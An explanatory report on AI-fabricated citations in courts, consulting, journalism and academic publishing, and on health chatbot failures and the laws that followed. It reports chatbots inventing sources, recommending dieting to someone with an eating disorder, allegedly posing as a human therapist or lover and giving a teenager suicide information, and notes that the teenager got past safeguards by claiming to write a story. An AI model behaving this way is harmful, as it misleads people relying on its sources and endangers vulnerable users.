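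An experiment with older models complicates the technical explanation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so Charlotin may still be right about 2026. But court cases multiplied in 2025, when the models already made far fewer errors than the one Schwartz had used. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, had also expected better technology to solve the problem by now. He knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected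 100 confirmed or suspected ones by October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's database includes a case when a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. He makes a few exceptions for cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database omits fakes that no one noticed and fakes that a judge noticed but ignored. An entry doesn't have to end in a penalty. Vaquill found that the database flags a professional sanction in only 116 of 587 US entries involving lawyers.

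Vaquill counted 4 of those lawyer entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Better collection may explain some of the jump in 2025, because the database started that year and Charlotin had to search for earlier decisions after the fact. His totals can be checked against those of Lexis and Westlaw, two commercial publishers that attach warnings to decisions discussing suspected AI fakes. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 Lexis had 889 such decisions and Westlaw had 797, while Charlotin had 1,058 from the United States. The three counts are close enough to rule out the idea that one enthusiast created the trend, but none of them includes fakes that the courts didn't notice.

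Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings. A Stanford team tried to estimate this for complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four county courts. The team used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing and looked for complaints more similar to these than to complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. The article warns that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Complaints are also a poor stand-in for briefs, where lawyers make most of their arguments from earlier cases.

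More people are also suing without lawyers. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of some 4.6 million cases, found that they brought about 11% of federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) for many years and 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Even if each of them used AI as carefully as before, courts would now see more fake citations.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, gives a cruder figure of one documented AI error for every 41,000 US cases since January 2023. This is far too low to use as a failure rate, because Clio divided the errors that courts caught by all lawsuits, including those in which nobody used AI. Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would give a more complete count of sanctions, but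 the number of AI-assisted filings would still be unknown.

The count also doesn't show how many fake citations courts would have seen without the new rules. Comparing judges who issued standing orders with similar judges who did not would give a better estimate, provided that both groups checked citations equally often.

### Who gets caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, used the database to find out which lawyers were filing fake citations. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she downloaded the US entries on October 9, 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, and removed three that did not belong, which left 114 cases from June 2023 to October 2025. She then read the court orders, identified the firms and looked up their size.

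Some cases involved several firms, so the sample contains 129 firms and public offices. Half were solo practices, and 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. An AI tool was named in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five, Microsoft's Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and LexisNexis's tools in three each.

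Small practices dominate the sample, but Pfefferkorn did not compare it with the mix of firms that file court papers. She says small practices also dominate the profession as a whole, so the 90% figure may overstate how much riskier they are. Large firms may also catch more of their own errors before a judge does.

Pfefferkorn's download also contained 160 cases involving people without lawyers, which she left out of her analysis. They can serve as a comparison group because ethics opinions and compulsory courses are aimed at lawyers. If those measures had made lawyers much more careful, the lawyers' share of new cases should have fallen. It was 42% in Pfefferkorn's data and about 39% among the entries added over the following year. The second figure comes from subtracting her figures from Vaquill's. The drop is small, especially since the growing number of people without lawyers should have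 lowered the share anyway. The comparison is rough, because lawyers may have adopted AI faster than other people, and many standing orders apply to both groups.

### Why the warning did not work better

Some lawyers seem not to have heard the warning. Pfefferkorn writes that in many of her cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong. She suspects that reaching everyone would take a signed declaration in every case in every court and compulsory courses in every state. Lawyers facing a penalty also have a reason to claim ignorance, so court orders probably overstate how common it is. The claim is more believable from people who represent themselves, since they have no professional body to warn them.

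Other lawyers knew the risk well. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned he had cited a made-up precedent, promised it wouldn't happen again, and then did it again. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the lawyer who signed a faulty brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, more than 200 of the firm's employees had completed its AI ethics training, and the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. The lawyer who signed the brief left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not check them himself.

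Checking takes time, which the small practices in Pfefferkorn's sample often lack. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking carefully. Finding out whether a case exists is quick, however, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for it, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer.

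Better models also make a quick check less likely to reveal fake citations. If a quarter of citations are false, as in the GPT-3.5 results, a lawyer who looks up five at random has about a 76% chance of finding at least one fake. At the best GPT-4o models' rate of 1.23%, the chance is about 6%. The lawyer would usually find nothing wrong and might stop checking. Charlotin made a similar point in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), calling AI "just too good — but not perfect".

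A careful lawyer might also have switched from ChatGPT to a product made for lawyers and still filed an error. Many of these products first search a collection of real decisions, then have a language model write an answer from the results. This makes an invented case less likely, but the model can still misread a real one. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library cites, found that such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Demir puts the figure for general-purpose models at 58% or more. These figures count questions answered wrongly, so they aren't comparable with the 1.23% of citations above, and the products have changed since the tests. Some sellers had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Charlotin later compared their marketing over time and found that most had overclaimed and then backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination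 marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

The database shows that legal products contributed, but not how much. By October 2026, 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries named a tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of these named a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model. The other 470 entries named no tool. The three explanations also overlap, since a lawyer who trusts an expensive research product has less reason to check its output.

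### From invented cases to real cases wrongly described

Charlotin's main categories are fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated items, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, though most people remember only the invented decisions.

*Leiske* shows that the less famous errors can survive a correction. The brief cited real cases but attributed invented quotations and legal claims to them, so a check that the cases existed would not have caught the errors. When the other side complained, the lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions, and it would have passed the same check.

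Even a real, relevant and correctly quoted source can be the wrong one. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the appeal deadline is 30 days. A chatbot could answer yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

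There are good reasons to expect a shift towards such errors. Search tools supply real cases, and a lawyer who remembers *Mata* will probably look for invented ones first. Demir tested how models behave when the right answer is missing. Models read passages from court opinions that cite another case, with the description of that case's holding removed, and had to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere, so the right answer was "none of these". The six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones may do better.

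The published figures don't show whether the shift has happened. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 US entries up to October 2025. A year later, Demir reported that 933 of 2,203 entries worldwide, or 42%, involved a real source that did not support the claim. These figures can't be read as a before and an after, because one entry can belong to several categories and the two figures measure different errors in different sets of countries. A proper test would track each category's share from quarter to quarter among lawyers in one country.

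Even that test would depend on what judges notice. A clerk can find an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it. If clerks began reading cited cases more closely, misdescriptions would appear to spread even if lawyers made no more of them. Without closer reading, the recorded total would fall if lawyers replaced invented cases with misdescribed ones, which could explain some of the decline in 2026.

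### Larger penalties

Several judges have concluded that small penalties do not work. An Indiana federal court wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", in a passage that Liu and colleagues quote. Penalties have since grown. In one Oregon case, fines and costs came to about $110,000, compared with $5,000 in *Mata*. A large penalty gives lawyers who know the risk a reason to check their citations when they are tempted to save time. The Alabama lawyer's broken promise suggests that a warning alone may not be enough.

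The typical penalty is still modest. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries include a dollar amount above $1, and the median of those amounts is $3,000. A lawyer who weighs the risk will also consider the chance of getting caught, which nobody knows. Larger fines cannot deter people who see no risk, and courts cannot punish non-lawyers by suspending a licence. Penalties and cases both rose in 2025, but this does not prove that penalties failed, because there might have been even more cases without them.

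Courts often reduce the penalty for a lawyer who admits the error. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages lawyers to be honest once a fake is discovered, but it also reduces the penalty they can expect for not checking their citations.

### Links and automatic checks

A court could instead require a working link to every case that a filing cites. Whoever drafts the filing would have to find each decision, and an invented one would usually have no page to link to. This would work even on someone who had never heard of *Mata*. Shay Elbaum has proposed a similar rule that would require people to attach copies of any unpublished decisions they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina.

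Both rules address invented cases, but a working link doesn't show that the brief describes a real case accurately. Links can also mislead. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same reference number. Attached copies can be fake too, as when Schwartz and LoDuca gave Castel "copies" that ChatGPT had written. And a link to a subscription database is of little use to people without lawyers if they can't open it.

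Software could compare the text of a brief with the cases it cites. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of real appeal briefs, half of which they altered, and 300 case descriptions written by language models. They then had AI agents look for errors in this material by searching legal databases. The table shows the results for GPT-5, their best checker, and what a reader could learn from a link alone.

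| Error | Would a link expose it? | Result for the GPT-5 checker |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Usually | Reliable |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | Yes, if the reader compares the names | Reliable |
| The page number is wrong | Only if someone reads that page | Caught 53% |
| The quotation is inexact | Only if someone searches the text | Caught 95% |
| The case does not support the claim | Only if someone reads the case | Caught 83% |

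Overall, the checker caught 84% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55%. If both figures describe the same set of citations, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would be larger in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test, in which about a quarter of the citations contained one. A few of the false alarms may have been correct warnings, because the checker also found genuine mistakes in briefs from before ChatGPT. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. A lawyer using a checker like this one would still have to open the cited case after every warning, and a court that ordered its use would add work for the people who already say they have no time.

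## Did other professions learn from the lawyers' mistake?

After May 2023, anyone who followed the news could have known that ChatGPT invents sources. The warning was about lawyers, but consultants, journalists and researchers also cite sources and had the same tools. Whether fabricated citations later spread to other occupations is a rough test of whether one profession's well-known failure protects another. The most informative cases are those where people and organisations acted before they had a failure of their own.

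### Judges, prosecutors and arbitrators

Judges knew about the lawyers' mistake because they were punishing it. Yet in 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew their own decisions after litigants pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Both told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used generative AI in drafting the decisions. The errors included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and invented quotations from defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

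Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting in his chambers, but only verbally. "I now have a written unequivocal policy", he told Grassley in a letter that The Western Journal quotes. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of each cited case. The printouts guard against the mistake in *Mata*. They would not show that an order names someone who was never part of the case, but the second reviewer might notice.

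The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, before the judges' admissions became public. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that this was the office's first guidance on AI and that the courts declined to share it. The office told Grassley that the guidance allows staff to use and experiment with AI and recommends that they consider disclosing that use. One federal judge had imposed a rule on lawyers three days after the *Mata* story broke, but the office took 26 months to advise the courts on their own use of AI.

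Prosecutors are lawyers, so the duties in *Mata* already applied to them. In Georgia, Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft the briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge. The order the judge issued in September 2025 contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. At a hearing in March 2026, the state's supreme court asked Leslie whether her proposed order had contained them, and she said she did not believe so. Nine days later she admitted she had not checked the AI's citations.

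In *Payne v. State*, decided on May 5, 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal education. The court did not need a new rule, because its Rule 7 already told lawyers to check filings for accuracy "as the rules already require", a phrase that also appears in the Fifth Circuit's 2024 notice. The court also cancelled the trial judge's order, barred both sides from drafting its replacement and urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because lawyers may have used AI to write them. That advice covers any error in a draft and applies to the judge who signs it as well as the lawyer who wrote it. Almost three years after *Mata*, the district attorney promised to add AI to her office's internet and social media policies.

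Quebec's Superior Court acted early, on October 24, 2023, five months after the *Mata* story. It told people to take their legal sources only from court websites, established publishers or public services, and to have a human review anything AI had written. The province's first court penalty for misuse of AI came two years later, in a case that Mondaq describes. In September 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council also told judges they could not delegate their decisions to a computer program.

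Neither warning prevented a failure in August 2025. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose, dismissed a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because its notice was late. Every article and decision he relied on was fictitious. The court's notice was for people filing papers in court, and the council's guidelines were for judges, so neither contained instructions for arbitrators.

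On April 22, 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had agreed that this arbitrator would decide, and the fictitious sources indicated that the arbitrator had handed the task to AI. He had no power to annul it just for getting the law wrong. The ruling therefore concerns who makes a decision as well as fake citations. It does not ban AI, and Sheehan wrote that a decision in which AI played a minor part might survive.

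### Consulting and journalism

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report on July 4, 2025, and errors in it came to light in August, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*. Emails released by the department show that after a journalist asked about the references, a senior official demanded an answer from Deloitte by the end of the day.

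Tadros and Karp (2025) revealed on October 5, in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, that Deloitte had admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars. The report's errors included academic works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The original report also misspelled a judge's name, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Deloitte removed more than a dozen references and footnotes from the corrected version.

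An invented court quotation is one of the errors *Mata* had publicised two years earlier. But management consultants don't need a licence, and no court or professional body reads their reports before clients do. The refund settled one contract but set no rule for what other consultants should check. A standard contract term requiring suppliers to disclose AI use and verify their sources would apply to every firm that wanted government work, including those that had never heard of *Mata*.

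Journalism made a similar mistake in May 2025, when the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of the books did not exist, although the list credited them to real authors. A freelance writer had used AI and had not checked the titles. King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, supplied the supplement. It said that it already had a strict policy against AI-created content, and it stopped working with the writer. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement, and promised closer oversight of outside material. Such oversight could catch any kind of error in that material if an editor reads it before publication.

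King Features and Judge Neals had both banned AI before their failures. A ban can make things worse when someone ignores it, because it gives editors and judges a reason to think there is no AI text to check. A rule requiring someone to look up every source works whether or not the writer admits to using AI.

### Academic publishers had rules first

Academic publishing has the clearest examples of early action. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, adopted a policy on language models on January 31, 2023, a month before the filing in *Mata*. The policy made authors responsible for any "incorrect references" and other errors these tools produced, according to the text UKSG (2023) reprinted.

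Other publishers also acted that winter, mainly because of worries about authorship and plagiarism. Within about a week in January, thousands of journals ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author, and *Science* banned text from AI tools altogether (Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*). In March, after several journals had listed ChatGPT as an author, Cambridge University Press required authors to declare their use of AI (Times Higher Education's *First AI ethics policy unveiled by Cambridge University Press* (2023)). These publishers were reacting to an embarrassment within academia, but not to fake references.

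The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language processing, was more specific. For its 2023 meeting, it told authors to read any reference a language model suggested and to meet the usual standards of accuracy. The organisers explained that they were well placed to see the problems because the tools came from their own field. They knew about the risk from their own work and did not need a court case to learn of it.

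Even so, researchers in this field, who probably understood language models best, were publishing many fake references two years after their own field had warned them. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched all papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, gives the yearly counts as 20 papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

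The main change after these failures was to the penalty. The table compares three organisations. ICLR is the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning meeting.

| Organisation | Earlier rule | Later response | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | January 2023: authors are responsible for all errors, including incorrect references | May 2026: a one-year ban | Clear proof that authors did not check AI output, such as a fake reference |
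| ACL | 2023: authors must read references that a model suggests | 2026: rejection of over 100 papers already accepted | A reference that does not exist, whether or not AI wrote it |
| ICLR | 2025: authors must disclose AI use and are responsible for falsehoods | November 2025: rejection of papers under review | Concrete evidence of false or invented content, or extensive undisclosed AI use |

In 2023 ACL's organisers wrote that their new question about AI was not meant to trigger automatic rejections. Three years later, ACL ran software over the final versions of accepted papers, had experts check each suspect reference, and rejected papers with confirmed problems shortly before publication. Their authors had to go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR said that it had anticipated the problem and now had to enforce its policy. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, likewise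 told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv's ban enforced existing standards.

Fake references at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, were found later. In January 2026, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero, which sells detection software, reported at least 100 invented citations after checking 4,841 papers (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). The citations came from at least 53 papers, or about 1%, according to *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a blog post on whether conferences should retract such papers or let authors correct them. The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines for one group of papers make authors responsible for references and require them to verify citations.

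All these organisations have broad rules about accuracy, but a fake reference is the easiest breach to prove, as it is in court. arXiv penalises a fake reference as a sign that nobody checked the rest of the paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper", 404 Media reports. But authors can learn to remove nonexistent references with software and leave every other error in place, and the penalty would then fix only the references.

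Enforcement is also patchy. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get past arXiv's moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Sigurðsson said detection tools soon go out of date because AI changes and authors adapt.

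Nobody has a good estimate of how many fake references there are, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* puts the number at about 147,000 for 2025. It measured how many of 111 million references from four archives matched no known work, then subtracted the share that had failed to match before language models became common. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the rates ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology archive, to 1.91% on SSRN, which is popular with economists and legal scholars.

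The Next Web describes another audit that found at least one fake reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Both studies found a rise, but they disagree widely about its size. At about 45 references per paper, even bioRxiv's rate would mean one fake for every ten or eleven papers, which would fit the other audit's 2025 figure only if nearly all the references in the affected papers were fake. The two studies cover different papers, and the subtraction method may also count ordinary citation errors, so the finding of a rise is more reliable than either total.

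### What a handful of cases can prove

Most of these cases are known because they were embarrassing. A consulting firm that began checking every source after *Mata* and never published a fake one would not have made the news, so the cases cannot show what share of professions learned from the lawyers, or whether consultants learned less than academics.

arXiv, ACL and the Quebec court all wrote rules before any scandal of their own, which disproves the claim that organisations do so only afterwards. It is harder to show that anyone outside law acted because of *Mata*. The academic rules of early 2023 came before the story broke, so *Mata* cannot have inspired them. The timing of Quebec's notice fits, but a court issued it, and courts had the most direct reason to follow an American case about court filings. Nothing in the Deloitte or reading list cases points to an earlier rule prompted by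 *Mata*.

As with the courts' penalties, the failures that followed early rules do not prove that the rules were useless. For a better test, researchers could choose a list of professional bodies without regard to scandals and record which ones had a rule by the end of 2023 requiring people to check AI output. They would then look for fake references in a random sample of work from each profession, so that press attention could not affect the count. This would be easiest in academic publishing, where most reference lists are public, and much harder in consulting, where clients keep many reports private.

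## How has health care responded to chatbot errors?

Chatbot companies, state legislatures and state attorneys general made most of the changes that followed the best-known health cases, while clinicians mostly received advice rather than rules. In those cases, a patient or a teenager used a chatbot at home, and no doctor or therapist took part. Medical boards and hospitals have little power over such conversations. In *Mata*, by contrast, the lawyers held licences, and a judge could punish them for trusting ChatGPT.

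### An eating disorder chatbot that recommended dieting

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, had run a helpline for more than 20 years when its chief executive, Liz Thompson, emailed the volunteers on March 31, 2023 to say it would "begin to pivot" to a chatbot called Tessa. NPR reported the plan on May 24. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and keep a daily calorie deficit. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Maxwell says the advice might sound harmless to most people, but a focus on weight loss "really fuels the eating disorder".

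Maxwell posted her concerns online and sent NEDA screenshots. The charity took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on May 30. This was less than a week after the helpline plan became news (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

The chatbot had changed between the researchers' tests and its failure. A team co-led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had built Tessa to choose from prewritten replies because they thought AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and that the charity would not have agreed.

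But generative AI does not explain every complaint. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as crisps. Rauws said this reply was prewritten, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. The wording was quickly removed. Early in 2023, according to Rauws, NEDA reported an answer from the new feature that broke its guidelines, and Cass dealt with that too. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, Tessa was patched at least twice before its famous failure, and neither patch prevented the next bad answer.

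Withdrawing Tessa protected its users from further errors of that kind, but it also left fewer services for the tens of thousands of people who had contacted the helpline each year. The failure's influence on binding rules is much harder to find. Some later state laws mention eating disorders, but legislators passed them after several teenagers had died and usually cited those deaths as the reason.

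### A patient who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He bought the bromide online and used it for three months. He had no psychiatric history, but he came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily.

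Bromism, or bromide poisoning, was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. It is now rare enough that doctors can miss it. A common laboratory test counts high levels of bromide as chloride, so the man's chloride reading was too high even though he had been avoiding chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

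ChatGPT's part in the case is uncertain. The doctors had no access to the conversation and wrote that they would never know exactly what the man had read. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and the doctors thought the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it also makes the failure hard to classify, because the chatbot may have given a correct answer about chemistry to someone asking about food.

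The report came out on August 5, 2025. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, referred Live Science to the company's terms of service, under which the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). OpenAI also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice (Live Science, *Diagnostic dilemma*). Such a prompt might have stopped the man, but only if the chatbot had recognised that his question was about health.

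Doctors have long used case reports to teach one another about unusual patients, so this failure reached clinicians in a familiar form. Eichenberger and colleagues concluded that doctors should consider bromism when a patient has new psychiatric symptoms and an odd chloride reading, and should keep AI in mind when asking where patients get health information. The advice about bromism would also help a patient who got bromide from a supplement and had never used a chatbot. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) gave that advice more attention than the advice about AI. It reviewed the history and sources of bromide poisoning and called the *New York Post*'s headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" sensational.

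### The deaths of young users

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on October 22, 2024. She alleged that its chatbots had presented themselves to him as a real person, a psychotherapist and a lover. The company announced new protections for minors the same day, including a notice that directs users who mention suicide to a crisis line. A year later it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

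Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It added parental controls in September 2025 and released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Two months later, Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended, according to the Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

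A lawsuit gives one side's account, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Nevertheless, both companies began to change their products, and officials began to act, before any court had decided who was at fault. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several companies whose chatbots children use as companions, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI he had "serious concerns", as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports. The same month, Raine's father and Garcia testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

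The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, also concentrated on the products. After Garcia sued, it urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. In June 2025 it published an advisory on AI and adolescents. A second advisory, in November, warned people not to use chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. These advisories mostly address companies, parents, users and governments. The APA published separate ethical guidance for its members on subjects such as informed consent, privacy and the accuracy of AI tools.

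### Two laws from 2025

Illinois and California passed the two laws people most often connect with these deaths. Both bills predate Raine's death. A state representative introduced the Illinois bill, Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), on January 28, 2025. California's Senate Bill 243 followed two days later, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an entry in a collection of AI laws. Garcia's lawsuit, by then three months old, may have influenced both. The governor of Illinois signed HB1806 on August 1, before Raine's parents sued and four days before the bromide report. The Raine case could therefore have helped only SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13.

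The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A violation can cost up to $10,000. Mario Treto, the regulator's head, justified the restriction in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* by citing the risk that computer programs will "generate responses that harm patients", though the Act itself lists no harmful responses.

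The Act also limits how therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but remain fully responsible for its output. If AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must first explain this to the client in writing and get the client's consent. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or produce treatment plans without a professional's review and approval. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that ban could stop a therapist from using software to look for signs of suicide risk in a client's messages.

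The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. For users known to be minors, the operator must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

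The table compares the two texts with errors that chatbots have made or could easily make.

| Error | Illinois Act | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Only if the service counts as therapy | Yes |
| Letting a user believe it is human | No | Yes |
| Showing a known minor sexually explicit images | No | Yes |
| Writing a treatment plan that no therapist reviews | Yes | No |
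| Giving dieting tips to someone with an eating disorder | Only if the service counts as therapy | No |
| Reinforcing a delusion | Only if the service counts as therapy | No |
| Suggesting a poisonous substitute for salt | No | No |
| Giving the wrong dose of a medicine | No | No |
| Failing to recognise a stroke or heart attack | No | No |

Neither law would clearly have covered Tessa. The Illinois Act exempts self-help and educational material that does not claim to be therapy, and NEDA had promoted Tessa as a "prevention resource". SB 243 might not have counted Tessa as a companion chatbot, and dieting advice would not have triggered its crisis protocol anyway. The bromide case falls further outside both laws because the patient was asking about his diet, not his mental health. He could still sue on other grounds, since SB 243 leaves other legal duties in place.

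Even the protocol for suicide may be weaker than it looks. According to news reports, ChatGPT repeatedly gave Raine crisis line details, and he learned to get around its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. A company that only added such referrals would be relying on a measure that had already failed in the best-known case. SB 243 goes further by requiring operators to prevent harmful content, but it leaves them to decide how. Starting in July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count will leave out users in danger who got no referral, and a rise could mean either better detection or more people in distress.

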